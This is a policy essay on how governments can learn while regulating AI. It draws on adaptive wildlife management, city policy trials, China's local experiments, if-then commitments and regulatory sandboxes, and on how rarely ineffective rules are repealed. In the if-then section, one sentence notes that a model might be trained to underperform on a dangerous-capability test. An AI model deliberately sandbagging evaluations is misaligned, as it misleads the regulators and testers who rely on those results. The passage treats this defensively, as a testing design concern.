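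Gibson and Tang suggest breakeven analysis for cases like this, where nobody can estimate the probability of disaster. The analyst calculates how effective a rule must be to do more good than harm. Suppose a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths that AI-aided medicine could have prevented, and the feared catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Supporters of limits can reasonably consider this a low bar. But if the delay let a more reckless developer take the lead, it could raise the probability by the same amount, adding expected deaths from catastrophe to the deaths from delayed medicine. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

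### The questions that divide the four positions

Some of the disagreement between the four positions concerns values, such as how to weigh a present patient against a future disaster. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does evidence of harm arrive early enough for governments to act on it? | Favours waiting, especially with the capacity to interpret the evidence | Favours measures already in force, including firm limits |
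| Do governments remove weak rules? | Favours trying many measures, since failures are brief | Favours waiting or building capacity, and stricter standards for any new rule |
| Do early norms shape later ones? | Favours early proposals and pilots, if they are good ones | Favours waiting, since a late start loses little |
| Could great and irreversible harm happen before governments learn enough? | Favours firm limits, if they can be strong and broad enough | Favours trying measures or waiting, since governments can correct their mistakes |

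The answers also affect one another. A portfolio works best if good early norms last and bad ones disappear, but inertia could preserve both. Early evidence can still be useless if a government lacks the staff to understand it or the power to respond.

Experience with other technologies can help answer the questions about evidence, weak rules and early norms. It is a poorer guide to how much harm could come first. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but AI may take over most of the work of designing its successors.

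## Whether governments learn in time and use what they learn

Since the 1970s, fisheries and wildlife agencies have tried to run policies as experiments. Their record is one of the few long tests of whether governments can learn from a policy while it is in force. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed the method, called adaptive management, partly because they were frustrated with attempts to predict a policy's effects by modelling alone (Rist, *Adaptive management*). The founding texts are Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) and Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986).

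### Policy as an experiment

Adaptive management begins with rival explanations. Suppose the catch in a fishery is falling, and some biologists blame overfishing while others blame warmer water. Managers turn each explanation into a model that predicts how the fish will respond to different policies. They then choose a policy for which the models predict different outcomes, such as closing half the fishing grounds for several years, and count the fish in both halves. They revise the policy based on which model predicted the results better.

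*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) divides adaptive management into six steps: agree on goals with the people affected, list several options, decide how to interpret the results, act, monitor, and adjust. An agency that skips the third step is only using trial and error, because it has made no prediction that the results could contradict.

Deliberate variation is important because past events rarely separate one cause from another. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, gives the example of lake trout, which declined catastrophically after fishing and parasitic sea lampreys both increased at about the same time. A model based on either cause can fit the record, but the two models lead to different policies. AI regulators could face the same problem. If a government tightens its testing rules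 in the same year that developers improve their safeguards, it will not be able to tell from a fall in accidents which change helped.

In active adaptive management, managers choose a policy partly to learn from it, even if another policy looks better in the short run. In the passive form, they choose whatever looks best on current evidence and learn from the results. Managers usually learn more from the active form, but it can be expensive. Walters reported that an experimental cut in hatchery salmon releases off British Columbia could cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in lost catches.

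### Why most programmes failed

By 1997, Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two others, the planners could find no practical experiment, and the rest either disappeared or turned into endless modelling. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which had never led to an experiment.

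Westgate and colleagues found similar results in the published literature. Of 1,336 articles that discussed adaptive management, only 61 claimed to carry it out. Those articles described 54 separate projects, of which half reported numerical results and 13 compared their results with an explicit model. These figures show that many more people recommend the method than use it. They are not a failure rate, because agencies may not publish everything they do and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting.

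Walters's 2007 article traces most of the failures to three causes: agencies lacked money for the extra monitoring, decision-makers would not admit uncertainty, and nobody did the hard work of leading a complicated new programme. His earlier article also blames self-interest, since researchers and managers saw experiments as a threat to their existing programmes. Outside groups could be hostile too. Australian environmentalists, for example, opposed a fishing experiment on the Great Barrier Reef because they wanted more of the reef closed to fishing.

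Some objections to the cost of experiments were weak. On the Hudson River, power companies could have tested their plants' effect on young fish by coordinating shutdowns, for several million dollars a year. Environmental groups were demanding cooling towers that could cost $1 billion. Even a 10% chance that the groups would succeed meant an expected cost of $100 million, so an experiment that might show the towers were unnecessary was a good investment.

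Governments with legal authority to experiment also need money for monitoring. California's Marine Life Protection Act required officials to evaluate protected areas adaptively. Walters writes in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that many people helped choose the areas, but few showed much interest in finding out whether they worked.

Small pilots can also mislead. Walters and a colleague wanted to reduce fishing across the Fraser River in Canada to see whether salmon would recover. Government biologists proposed a cheaper test at one or a few spawning sites. Walters objected that salmon might return to abandoned sites only once the whole population had grown, so a small test would miss the main benefit. A pilot of an AI safety rule has the same weakness if the rule works only when every developer follows it.

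### The duck-hunting programme

The best-known success is the US programme for setting duck-hunting rules. Americans had argued since the 1960s about whether hunting reduced the number of mallards, and *Accumulating evidence in ecology* describes repeated analyses that failed to settle the question. Some thought each duck shot meant one fewer the following spring, while others thought hunting losses were largely offset because more of the remaining ducks survived.

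In 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service stopped trying to settle the argument about survival before acting. It combined the two theories of survival with two theories of reproduction to make four models, and gave each a weight of 25% (Johnson 2011, *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*). Every year, each model predicts the number of mallards, and biologists count the birds and give more weight to the models that predicted best. The agency then uses the weighted models to choose between closed, restrictive, moderate and liberal hunting seasons (*State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States*).

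In a simplified example, two theories start with equal weights, and one year's count is twice as likely under the first theory as under the second. The first theory's weight rises from 50% to 67%, and after three such years it reaches 89%. By 2007, the actual weights favoured the theory that hunting reduces the population, and the agency was following a more cautious policy than in the programme's early years. Neither side had to concede the argument first, because the agency had decided in advance how new evidence would change the rules.

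The programme is passive, since the agency does not choose hunting seasons to learn from them. Johnson and Kendall (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, expected the passive approach to work nearly as well as the best active programme. But *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* warns that a model can gain weight merely by being the best of several inadequate ones. A change in the weights therefore does not prove that the agency has found the truth. The most important cause of changes in mallard numbers may also lie outside the agency's control. Numbers have fallen recently, and scientists quoted in Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* attribute the decline mainly to drought and lost habitat rather than hunting.

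Several conditions helped the programme last. One agency has legal power over the hunting season, and biologists already survey the birds and produce a new count every year. The season's rules also expire annually, so the agency has to make a decision. Few AI rules have all these advantages.

Even this programme has struggled with rulemaking paperwork. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) explains that the agency had to publish at least four rule documents a year. For the 2018 to 2025 seasons, it published the final one an average of seven days before hunting began. In June 2026, it issued a rule replacing this process with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the data required a change, though it would still decide on harvest levels annually. The rule was due to take effect in August unless the agency received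 significant objections. An AI regulator that wanted to update a threshold every few months would need a similarly simple procedure.

### Preparing the next step in advance

An agency that learns its policy is failing may still need years to design a replacement. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, describes how to prepare one in advance. Planners list the available actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal. They then draw a map, like a metro map, that shows when they could switch from one action to another and which early choices would rule out later ones. Finally, they choose which facts to monitor, called signposts, and set a trigger for each next action.

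Suppose a dike is adequate until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and building a flood barrier takes 20 years. If the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, construction has to start when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If it is rising by 1.5 centimetres a year, construction has to start at 20 centimetres. The method is useful under deep uncertainty because planners don't need to agree on the sea level in 2100, though they do need to know roughly how fast the sea will rise while they build.

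That is harder to know for AI, because abilities can improve suddenly, as they did with the first reasoning models. A trigger gives no warning if one new model passes both the trigger and the level the government considers dangerous.

### Whether cities used their own results

Learning from a trial is useful only if the government changes what it does. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Most tested small changes to a letter or email, such as a simpler request to pay an overdue traffic fine. The cities had good reason to use the results, since the changes were cheap, local officials had helped design them, and the evidence came from the cities' own residents.

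Even so, the cities adopted only 27% of the changes. They adopted 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that appeared to make matters worse. They adopted changes with larger benefits more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city was already sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities kept using the tested message in 14 of 21 cases where the trial modified an existing one, but in only 6 of 52 where it introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to inertia, because staff already had a routine for sending the existing messages. Adopting every change that worked would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the cities achieved about 0.9.

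Such neglect can make an otherwise worthwhile trial a waste of money. In Listokin's example of a policy with a 20% chance of success, trying the policy was worth $584 if the government would always keep a policy that worked, compared with $500 for keeping the old one. If the government goes back to the old policy after 70% of successes, the trial is worth only about $495. With these figures, a trial is worthwhile only if the government has at least a 34% chance of keeping a successful policy.

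The cities' experience suggests testing changes to procedures that an agency already runs. A regulator that receives safety reports could vary the questions and keep the version that produces the most useful answers. This is harder at the start of AI regulation, when most procedures are new. This difficulty gives some support to Winter and Bullock's proposal to build capacity first, since an established agency would have more procedures to improve.

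### China's policy experiments

China's central government has tested policies locally on a much larger scale. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments between 1980 and 2020. The experiments lasted 2.25 years on average, and about 54% led to a national policy. The government rarely cancelled failed experiments outright. Usually it quietly stopped expanding them.

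China had a higher adoption rate than the American cities, but it did not necessarily learn more from its trials. In about 81% of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. China's planning agency wanted representative sites, but Wang and Yang traced nearly half of this bias to political incentives, such as local officials' hopes of promotion. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy areas under trial, and this extra spending did not continue when the policies became national.

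The central government did not fully allow for these advantages. If a test site received unexpected income from land sales during a trial, the policy was more likely to become national, although the windfall was not evidence that the policy worked. After national adoption, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than others. Experimentation may also have weakened. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) found in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost.

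A voluntary AI pilot could be biased in the same way. Suppose a testing rule prevents 80% of dangerous failures at companies with strong safety teams but only 20% at other companies. A pilot with four strong companies and one weak one would show an average reduction of 68%. If the industry has one strong company for every four weak ones, the average across the industry would be 32%. Regulatory sandboxes that rely on volunteers have the same problem. A regulator could reduce the bias by choosing participants at random, or at least by requiring some reluctant companies to take part.

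### Judging a rule before the next models arrive

With the compute behind leading models doubling about every six months, AI changes considerably during even a fairly quick trial:

| Process | Time | Growth in compute over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting who pays a fine after a new letter | 3 months | 1.4 times |
| One annual round of the duck programme | 1 year | 4 times |
| Getting new money for US government AI testers through the normal budget | About 15 months | Nearly 6 times |
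| An average Chinese policy experiment | 2.25 years | 23 times |

Listokin's trial would stop being worthwhile after a little under four years, but a trial of an AI rule could become outdated well before then. How quickly depends on what the government is trying to learn. The cost of filling in a safety report probably changes little from one model to the next, so a two-year trial would still be informative. But the government may learn little about a much more capable model from a two-year-old test of whether a safeguard resists misuse.

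Rules are especially hard to evaluate when accidents are rare. Suppose a rule halves the number of serious AI incidents, and incidents happen independently. A regulator comparing equal periods before and after the rule would need about 24 incidents in the first period for the expected fall to be twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. If there were 100 incidents a year before the rule, each period could be three months. With ten a year, each would need to be nearly two and a half years, and with one a year, 24 years. Growing use of AI would complicate the comparison further.

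Regulators could learn faster by counting events that are more common than disasters, such as near misses and failed safety tests. They would then have to assume that rules that reduce near misses also reduce disasters, which may be wrong if the two have different causes.

### What the AI proposals add

Several recent proposals would apply these ideas to AI. The September 2026 paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center draws on work by Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar who has long argued that governments should design regulation so that they can learn from it. The paper recommends periodic reviews, and planning for extreme outcomes before there is any sign of them. It warns that companies may evade rules, so governments should try to prevent harm but also prepare to cope with any that remains.

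Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, worries more about evasion, where a company might split up or rename a high-risk system to avoid a legal category without making the system safer. Paz would treat each rule as a hypothesis and simulate companies' responses before adopting it. Simulation can save money. On the Kootenai River, Walters and a colleague used a model to rule out two explanations for the decline of sturgeon, either of which could have led to wasteful spending. But in seven of Walters's other cases, agencies kept gathering data and refining their models and had still not run an experiment.

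*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviews every three or six months, with stricter controls that start automatically when certain abilities or incidents appear. That schedule could keep up with new models better than annual reviews, but Xavier acknowledges that the framework is untested. Paz's framework is also only a proposal. The evidence that adaptive rules can work comes mainly from managing ducks and other wildlife, where technology changes slowly and the animals do not plan ways around the rules.

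### An if-then rule in detail

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) popularised rules of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". A government could write such a rule for the danger that AI might help an untrained person make a biological weapon:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of 50 untrained volunteers complete a harmless laboratory exercise with help from a model whose safeguards are off |
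| Threshold | 15 volunteers, or 30% |
| Response | Only vetted laboratories may use the model until its developer shows that, with safeguards on, fewer than 10% succeed |
| Who decides | A public testing institute publishes the result, and the restriction starts automatically; a minister may suspend it once, for 60 days, with published reasons |

The threshold has to be below the level that officials consider intolerable. Suppose that level is 40%, each generation of models raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, and testing and preparing the restriction take as long as one generation. The threshold should be 30%. If each generation adds 20 points, the threshold should be 20%. A government that can't predict the next increase could require developers to delay release until the test is complete, but that rule would be closer to the firm limits that Amodei and others propose.

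Chance also affects the result. If the true success rate is 40%, there is about a 5% chance that fewer than 15 volunteers will succeed and the institute will miss the danger. If the true rate is only 20%, there is about a 6% chance of a false alarm. A larger group would make both errors less likely but would take more time and money to test. Developers might also train a model to perform badly on the exercise, so the institute would need to vary it and keep some versions secret.

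Wiener and the economist Lori Bennear distinguish adaptive rules that change automatically from those that change only if an official decides to change them. An automatic response is faster and harder for lobbyists to block, but it can enforce a threshold that no longer makes sense. As a compromise, the example lets a minister suspend the restriction briefly. Compulsory publication is also important, since the US testing centre stopped publishing its results in 2026.

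Vague triggers can fail in court as well as in practice. In *NRDC v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal judge rejected a plan to protect a threatened fish in California partly because it did not commit officials to any definite action if the fish declined.

### Measuring the speed of learning

A government learns fast enough if it can detect a problem, decide on a response and carry it out before serious harm occurs. It could measure how long it takes to respond by recording when evidence against a rule first appeared and when the rule changed. For example, reasoning models exposed a weakness in training-compute thresholds in late 2024, and two years later the EU's threshold is still in force. A public register of such dates for many AI rules would show whether that delay is typical.

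Governments could also state before each trial which results would lead them to keep, change or drop the rule. Researchers could then compare what governments did after good and bad results. In the American cities, the adoption rate was only five percentage points higher after clear successes than after apparent failures. A government that used its evidence well would show a much larger gap. Supporters and opponents of a rule could also publish rival predictions, as the duck programme does with its models, so that the results would support one side or the other.

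The length of the warning is harder to measure. Researchers could take AI harms that have already occurred and check how long before each one a similar ability or failure appeared in testing. If warnings typically came two years ahead and governments needed one year to respond, waiting for a warning would be reasonable for harms of that kind. If they came only six months ahead, governments would need measures in force before the warnings arrived.

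## What regulatory sandboxes have taught regulators

In a regulatory sandbox, officials can watch a product in use before it goes on general sale, so they may get evidence of harm earlier. According to Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the idea came from Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. But a clinical trial usually compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not, and regulators have rarely built such a comparison into a sandbox.

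### How a sandbox runs

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced its sandbox for financial technology in 2015 and admitted the first companies in November 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes four steps: application, selection, testing and exit. A company applies with a product and a plan for testing it. The FCA selects companies whose products are genuinely new, would benefit consumers and need the regulator's help, and it expects safeguards for customers. A case officer then helps each company design its test and understand the rules. The company sells the product to a limited number of customers and reports to the FCA regularly. After six months it submits a final report and leaves, often applying for permanent authorisation.

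Other sandboxes follow a similar pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* found that they often admit four to twenty organisations at a time, for three months to two years. Afterwards, the regulator often writes its own report on what it learned, which it may publish or share only with other officials. The report could lead to rule changes, but usually nobody has to act on it.

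Sandboxes also differ in whether they relax the rules. Utah can exempt a participant from state laws or cap its fines for up to two years, while an AI sandbox in the European Union cannot relax the AI Act. When a regulator waives a rule for a test and no harm results, it has some evidence that the rule is unnecessary. If no rules are waived, the regulator learns which ones are unclear or expensive to follow, but not what would happen without them. Relaxing rules is therefore more useful for deciding which ones to remove, though it exposes customers to more risk.

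### What the UK sandbox did for companies

Most of the evidence on sandboxes concerns how they help companies rather than what regulators learn from them. Cornelli and colleagues studied whether the UK sandbox helped start-ups raise money. The FCA had accepted 118 companies in five rounds by April 2019. The main analysis covers 56 of them and compares those that had already entered with those that would enter later. A second analysis compares sandbox companies with 158 similar ones that never took part.

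Both analyses found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, or roughly $700,000 for a deal of average size. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose from about 6% to 9%. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. The $700,000 figure probably overstates the typical gain, because a few very large deals raised the average. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that sandbox companies were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

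Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox reassured investors and made regulation easier to deal with. The effect was larger for small and young companies, which investors know least about, and smaller for companies whose chief executive already had a background in financial law.

The main weakness is that the FCA chose promising companies, which might have raised more money anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem, because the FCA chose both groups and their fundraising followed similar trends before entry. The comparison does not remove the problem, because companies may apply just when they are ready to grow.

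Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They matched each sandbox company with one similar company, which gave 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. The sandbox companies did better than their matches, but not significantly better than they had done before entering. This suggests that their advantage came more from the FCA selecting stronger companies than from the sandbox itself. The two studies may still be compatible. Hellmann and colleagues followed fundraising for up to three years after entry, so a boost that faded after two years would be hard to detect in such a small sample.

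Sandboxes may have helped companies that did not take part. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. One explanation is that competitors can copy a company's way of meeting a rule once a regulator has accepted it. But sandbox companies came from unusually busy industries, which might have kept growing without the sandbox.

Neither study measured what the FCA learned. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effect on consumers. Their results show that investors trusted the FCA's choices. That is weak evidence that the products were safe, and it doesn't indicate whether the rules improved.

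### Whether any sandbox changed a rule

Utah's sandbox is the one most likely to have led to a new law. A 2024 statute created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the AI Lab. The lab spent its first half-year on mental health, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that this work led to HB 452, a state law on mental health chatbots. The Forum does not report how many companies took part or how their products performed. The lab also consulted academics, industry experts and members of the public, and those consultations may have influenced the law more than any test did.

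Texas has had less time to learn from its sandbox. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026, allows companies to test AI systems in a state sandbox for up to 36 months, so no full-length test can have finished yet. By the time one does, the products tested may no longer be in use.

More often, a sandbox leads to guidance on existing law. The French data protection authority, CNIL, worked with the national employment agency on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. It then recommended filtering sensitive terms and using standard prompts to tell users to enter as little personal data as possible. These recommendations showed other organisations how CNIL would apply the law.

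Some sandboxes put more emphasis on teaching the regulator. The UK's medicines regulator launched AI Airlock in 2024 to identify the difficulties of regulating AI medical devices (Kaivanto, 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*). Brazil started its AI sandbox before passing an AI law, so legislators could still use the results. Neither example yet shows that a trial changed a binding rule. Ahern finds very little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and regulators do not always publish their reports, so such changes may have gone unrecorded.

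### The European Union's late start

The AI Act requires every EU member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one. Spain opened the first in 2025, with 12 "high-risk" systems, the category subject to the Act's strictest product requirements. According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the experience enabled the Spanish authority to publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the Act. El Derecho's *España concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial de Europa* (2026) reported that the sandbox had ended successfully. Spain ran it before the high-risk requirements applied, so companies could prepare and legislators could still correct mistakes easily.

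Few other countries were ready. In August 2025, Ahern counted only one working sandbox among the 27 member states, the Spanish one. As Marcelin reports the count, five other states were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans, which leaves one state unaccounted for. There was still only one in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

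EU governments originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. The EU has since moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). The law making the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). Governments that need an extra year to open a sandbox will struggle to use one to keep up with AI.

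Participants in an EU sandbox avoid fines under the Act if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage to other people. They can use documents from the sandbox as evidence that they comply, though regulators do not have to presume compliance. National authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on incidents and lessons, which could inform later changes to the Act, but the office has received little so far because few sandboxes are open.

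On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, including sandboxes that relax rules. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the non-binding principles call for procedures to stop tests that fail or could cause harm, and for guidance on analysing results. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, saw the Commission's draft as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If Divissenko is right, sandboxes could become a way to find rules that governments should cut.

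### When to wait and monitor

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable evidence, to explain when a sandbox makes sense. A regulator can make two mistakes: blocking a harmless product or allowing a harmful one. Its decision depends on the ratio of their expected costs:

R = (probability of harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) / (probability of harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

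Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. The regulator also has a test that gives the product a danger score. Harmless products score 0 on average and harmful ones score d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A larger d′ therefore means a more informative test. The regulator keeps expected costs lowest by blocking any product that scores above

x* = ln(R)/d′ + d′/2

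Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being harmful, wrongly blocking it causes a loss of 10, wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 90, and d′ is 1. The ratio is then 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The regulator will block 69% of harmful products and 31% of harmless ones, so its decision depends heavily on the score. If wrongly allowing the product causes a loss of 9,000 instead, the threshold falls to about −4.1. Only about one harmless product in 50,000 would score below it, so the regulator may as well block the product without testing it.

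Kaivanto compares the possible decisions to traffic lights. The regulator should block the product immediately if the ratio is very low (red) and allow it immediately if the ratio is very high (green). In between, the evidence could change the decision, so the best policy is to "wait and monitor" (amber). The table shows where the amber range lies if the regulator ignores evidence with no more than a 1% chance of changing its decision.

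| Quality of the test (d′) | Block at once if R is below | Allow at once if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (0.2) | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| Moderate (1) | 0.06 | 17 |
| Good (2) | 0.0013 | 775 |

With better tests, waiting makes sense in more cases. This supports Winter and Bullock's view that a government should build its capacity to test AI while it waits. With a poor test, even a modest difference between the two expected losses is enough to decide whether to allow or block AI before any testing. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the science treat the test's power to discriminate (d′) as zero, so they will want to block AI at once if they fear it, or allow it at once if they value it.

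In this model, a sandbox keeps the ratio in the amber range by limiting how many people use the product and for how long. A smaller trial limits the possible harm, but it also limits the benefit that society would lose if the regulator blocked it. If a trial with 1% of the users carries 1% of the harm and 1% of the benefit, the ratio does not change. The sandbox helps only if harm falls faster than benefit. This can happen because a supervisor can end the test early, or because the harm occurs only when very many people use the product. In the second case, the trial is safe but cannot reveal the harm, because too few people take part for it to occur.

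To use the model, the regulator must also estimate how bad each mistake would be. That may be possible for a hiring tool, but a general-purpose AI model has too many possible uses, including malicious ones, for anyone to list them all. Kaivanto therefore concludes that the model can justify sandboxes for particular applications of general-purpose AI but not for general-purpose AI models themselves. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox aims more narrowly to get developers and outside testers to agree on common tests for generative AI products.

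### What a small trial cannot show

When a small sandbox trial finds no harm, that is weak evidence about rare harms. If an AI product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The regulator would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance. If the product later reached ten million people, it would harm about 1,000 of them.

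Each round also includes few companies, about 25 on average in the UK sandbox. If 2% of all companies would seriously mislead their customers, a random group of 25 would have a 60% chance of including none of them. Sandbox participants are not random, because dishonest companies have little reason to invite a regulator to watch them. The users may also be unrepresentative. Kaivanto distinguishes careful, careless and malicious users, and a trial with a limited group of customers may include few malicious ones. Regulators could partly correct for this by hiring people to attack the product.

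Harms that spread through society are even harder to find. If every bank used the same AI model to decide when to sell shares, they might all sell at once and cause a crash, but one bank testing the model would see nothing unusual. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review think the UK sandbox made companies look properly regulated without dealing with risks to the whole financial system.

Companies may also choose the most lenient sandbox available, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". EU regulators cannot waive the AI Act, but some could interpret it more generously or supervise tests less closely than others. Sandboxes would then also produce worse evidence, because companies with serious problems to hide might choose the regulators least likely to find them. Article 58 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to reduce such differences between regulators through common rules on selection,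 monitoring and exit reports. Arbitrage is limited in the United States because a waiver from Utah does not protect a company in California.

Making sandboxes stricter could drive companies away. Participation in the EU is voluntary, and Ahern notes that a company might decline because it has to share confidential information, gets no relief from the rules, and leaves without a presumption that its product complies. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time. Ahern writes that they help "the chosen few, not the many" and that advice centres can help far more small companies. Sandboxes fit the portfolio approach in that they are easy to end, but they can be expensive to run.

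Regulators could learn more from sandboxes by choosing companies by lottery when there are more suitable applicants than places, and by also following the companies that lose. In a recent round, CNIL chose six projects from more than fifteen applications. The companies that lost a lottery would form the control group implied by Walport's comparison with clinical trials, and researchers would no longer have to guess how much of a company's success came from selection.

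## Whether weak rules are removed

If sandbox places were assigned by lottery, a regulator could tell more clearly whether a rule works, but a rule that doesn't work stays in force until someone ends it. The case for trying many measures assumes that governments end ineffective rules fairly quickly.

### How quickly failures have to go

In Listokin's example, Policy A is worth $500. Policy B costs $20 to introduce and has a one in five chance of being worth $1,200; otherwise it yields nothing. Suppose the government removes a failed B with probability r each year, rather than always abandoning it after the first year.

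Let F be the value today of having a failed B in force. It yields nothing this year. At the end of the year, the government goes back to A with probability r, which is then worth $500. Otherwise it still has a failed policy worth F. At a 10% discount rate,

F = [500r + (1 − r)F] / 1.1

which simplifies to F = 500r / (0.1 + r). Trying B first is therefore worth

−20 + (0.2 × 1,200) + 0.8F = 220 + 400r / (0.1 + r)

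This is more than $500 only if r exceeds 28/120, or about 23% a year.

| Chance of removing a failure each year | Failures still in force after ten years | Value of trying B first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $584 |
| 50% | 0.1% | $553 |
| 23% | 7% | $500 |
| 10% | 35% | $420 |
| 5% | 60% | $353 |
| 1% | 90% | $256 |

The required removal rate is lower for policies that are more likely to succeed. If B had a 30% chance of success, the government would need a rate of about 8% a year, but at a 10% chance it would need 80%. The required rate also rises if failure is harmful. It is 23% when a failed B yields nothing, 30% when it costs $10 a year, and 57% when it costs $50.

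Removal also has to be selective. If the government is as likely to end B when it works as when it fails, no removal rate makes the trial worthwhile, because B yields only $24 a year on average while it lasts and A yields $50. A new administration that scraps its predecessor's rules may remove many of them without being any more likely to remove the ones that fail.

### How often laws and programmes end

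Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973, which implies a death rate of about 0.3% a year. David Lewis (2002) used a broader list and got a more encouraging result: 62% of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. If the typical agency on that list was created 25 years before 1997, the death rate was about 4% a year. At that rate, trying Listokin's Policy B would be worth only about $334.

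Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and also rejected the idea that programmes last forever. They found that a programme's survival depended heavily on whether the parties' strength in Congress had changed since its creation. Jordan Ragusa likewise gives party control and party unity a large role in explaining the repeal of landmark laws since 1951. This is discouraging for a portfolio approach, because a change of majority can end a successful programme as easily as a failed one.

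Research on "policy accumulation" suggests that rules build up in other countries too. Christian Adam, Steffen Hurka and colleagues (2019) found that rich democracies kept adding environmental and social policies for decades and rarely abolished any. They argue that the growing number of policies overloads the officials who implement them and makes each policy harder to evaluate. A government with twenty overlapping AI rules could have both problems.

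These figures probably understate how often governments end small trials, because an agency with staff and a building is harder to close than a pilot with an end date. Legislatures also sometimes repeal AI statutes, as Colorado did with its 2024 AI law. Still, a removal rate of 23% a year is several times higher than any rate in the research on agencies, so a government that puts its experiments into ordinary permanent statutes should not assume it will achieve that rate.

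### Why rules outlast their usefulness

Some weak rules survive because companies have already paid the setup costs, so repeal would save little. Suppose a rule costs companies 100 to set up and 10 a year to follow, and brings benefits of 12 a year. At a 10% discount rate, the benefits are worth 120 and the costs 200, so the government should never have adopted it. But once companies have paid the 100, the rule brings a net benefit of 2 a year, and the government is right to keep it.

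Listokin considers such sunk costs the most important reason that policies are hard to reverse, ahead of catastrophe and political inertia. He concludes that policies are "more reversible than commonly appreciated", because many have small sunk costs compared with their effects. This seems right for a duty to report AI incidents, but it would be less true of a rule that made developers rebuild their data centres.

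Other rules survive because someone benefits from them. A company that has already paid to comply may want the rule to stay, since new competitors would have to pay as well. Auditors and consultants who help companies comply also depend on the rule for work. Support from these groups does not prove that a rule is bad, but legislators hear more from them than from the many people who would each gain a little from its repeal.

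The third obstacle is the number of people who must agree. To repeal a US statute, reformers normally need the House, the Senate and the president. If each has an independent 60% chance of supporting the repeal, the chance that all three do is about 22%. Republicans controlled all three in 2017 and still failed by one Senate vote to repeal parts of the 2010 health insurance law.

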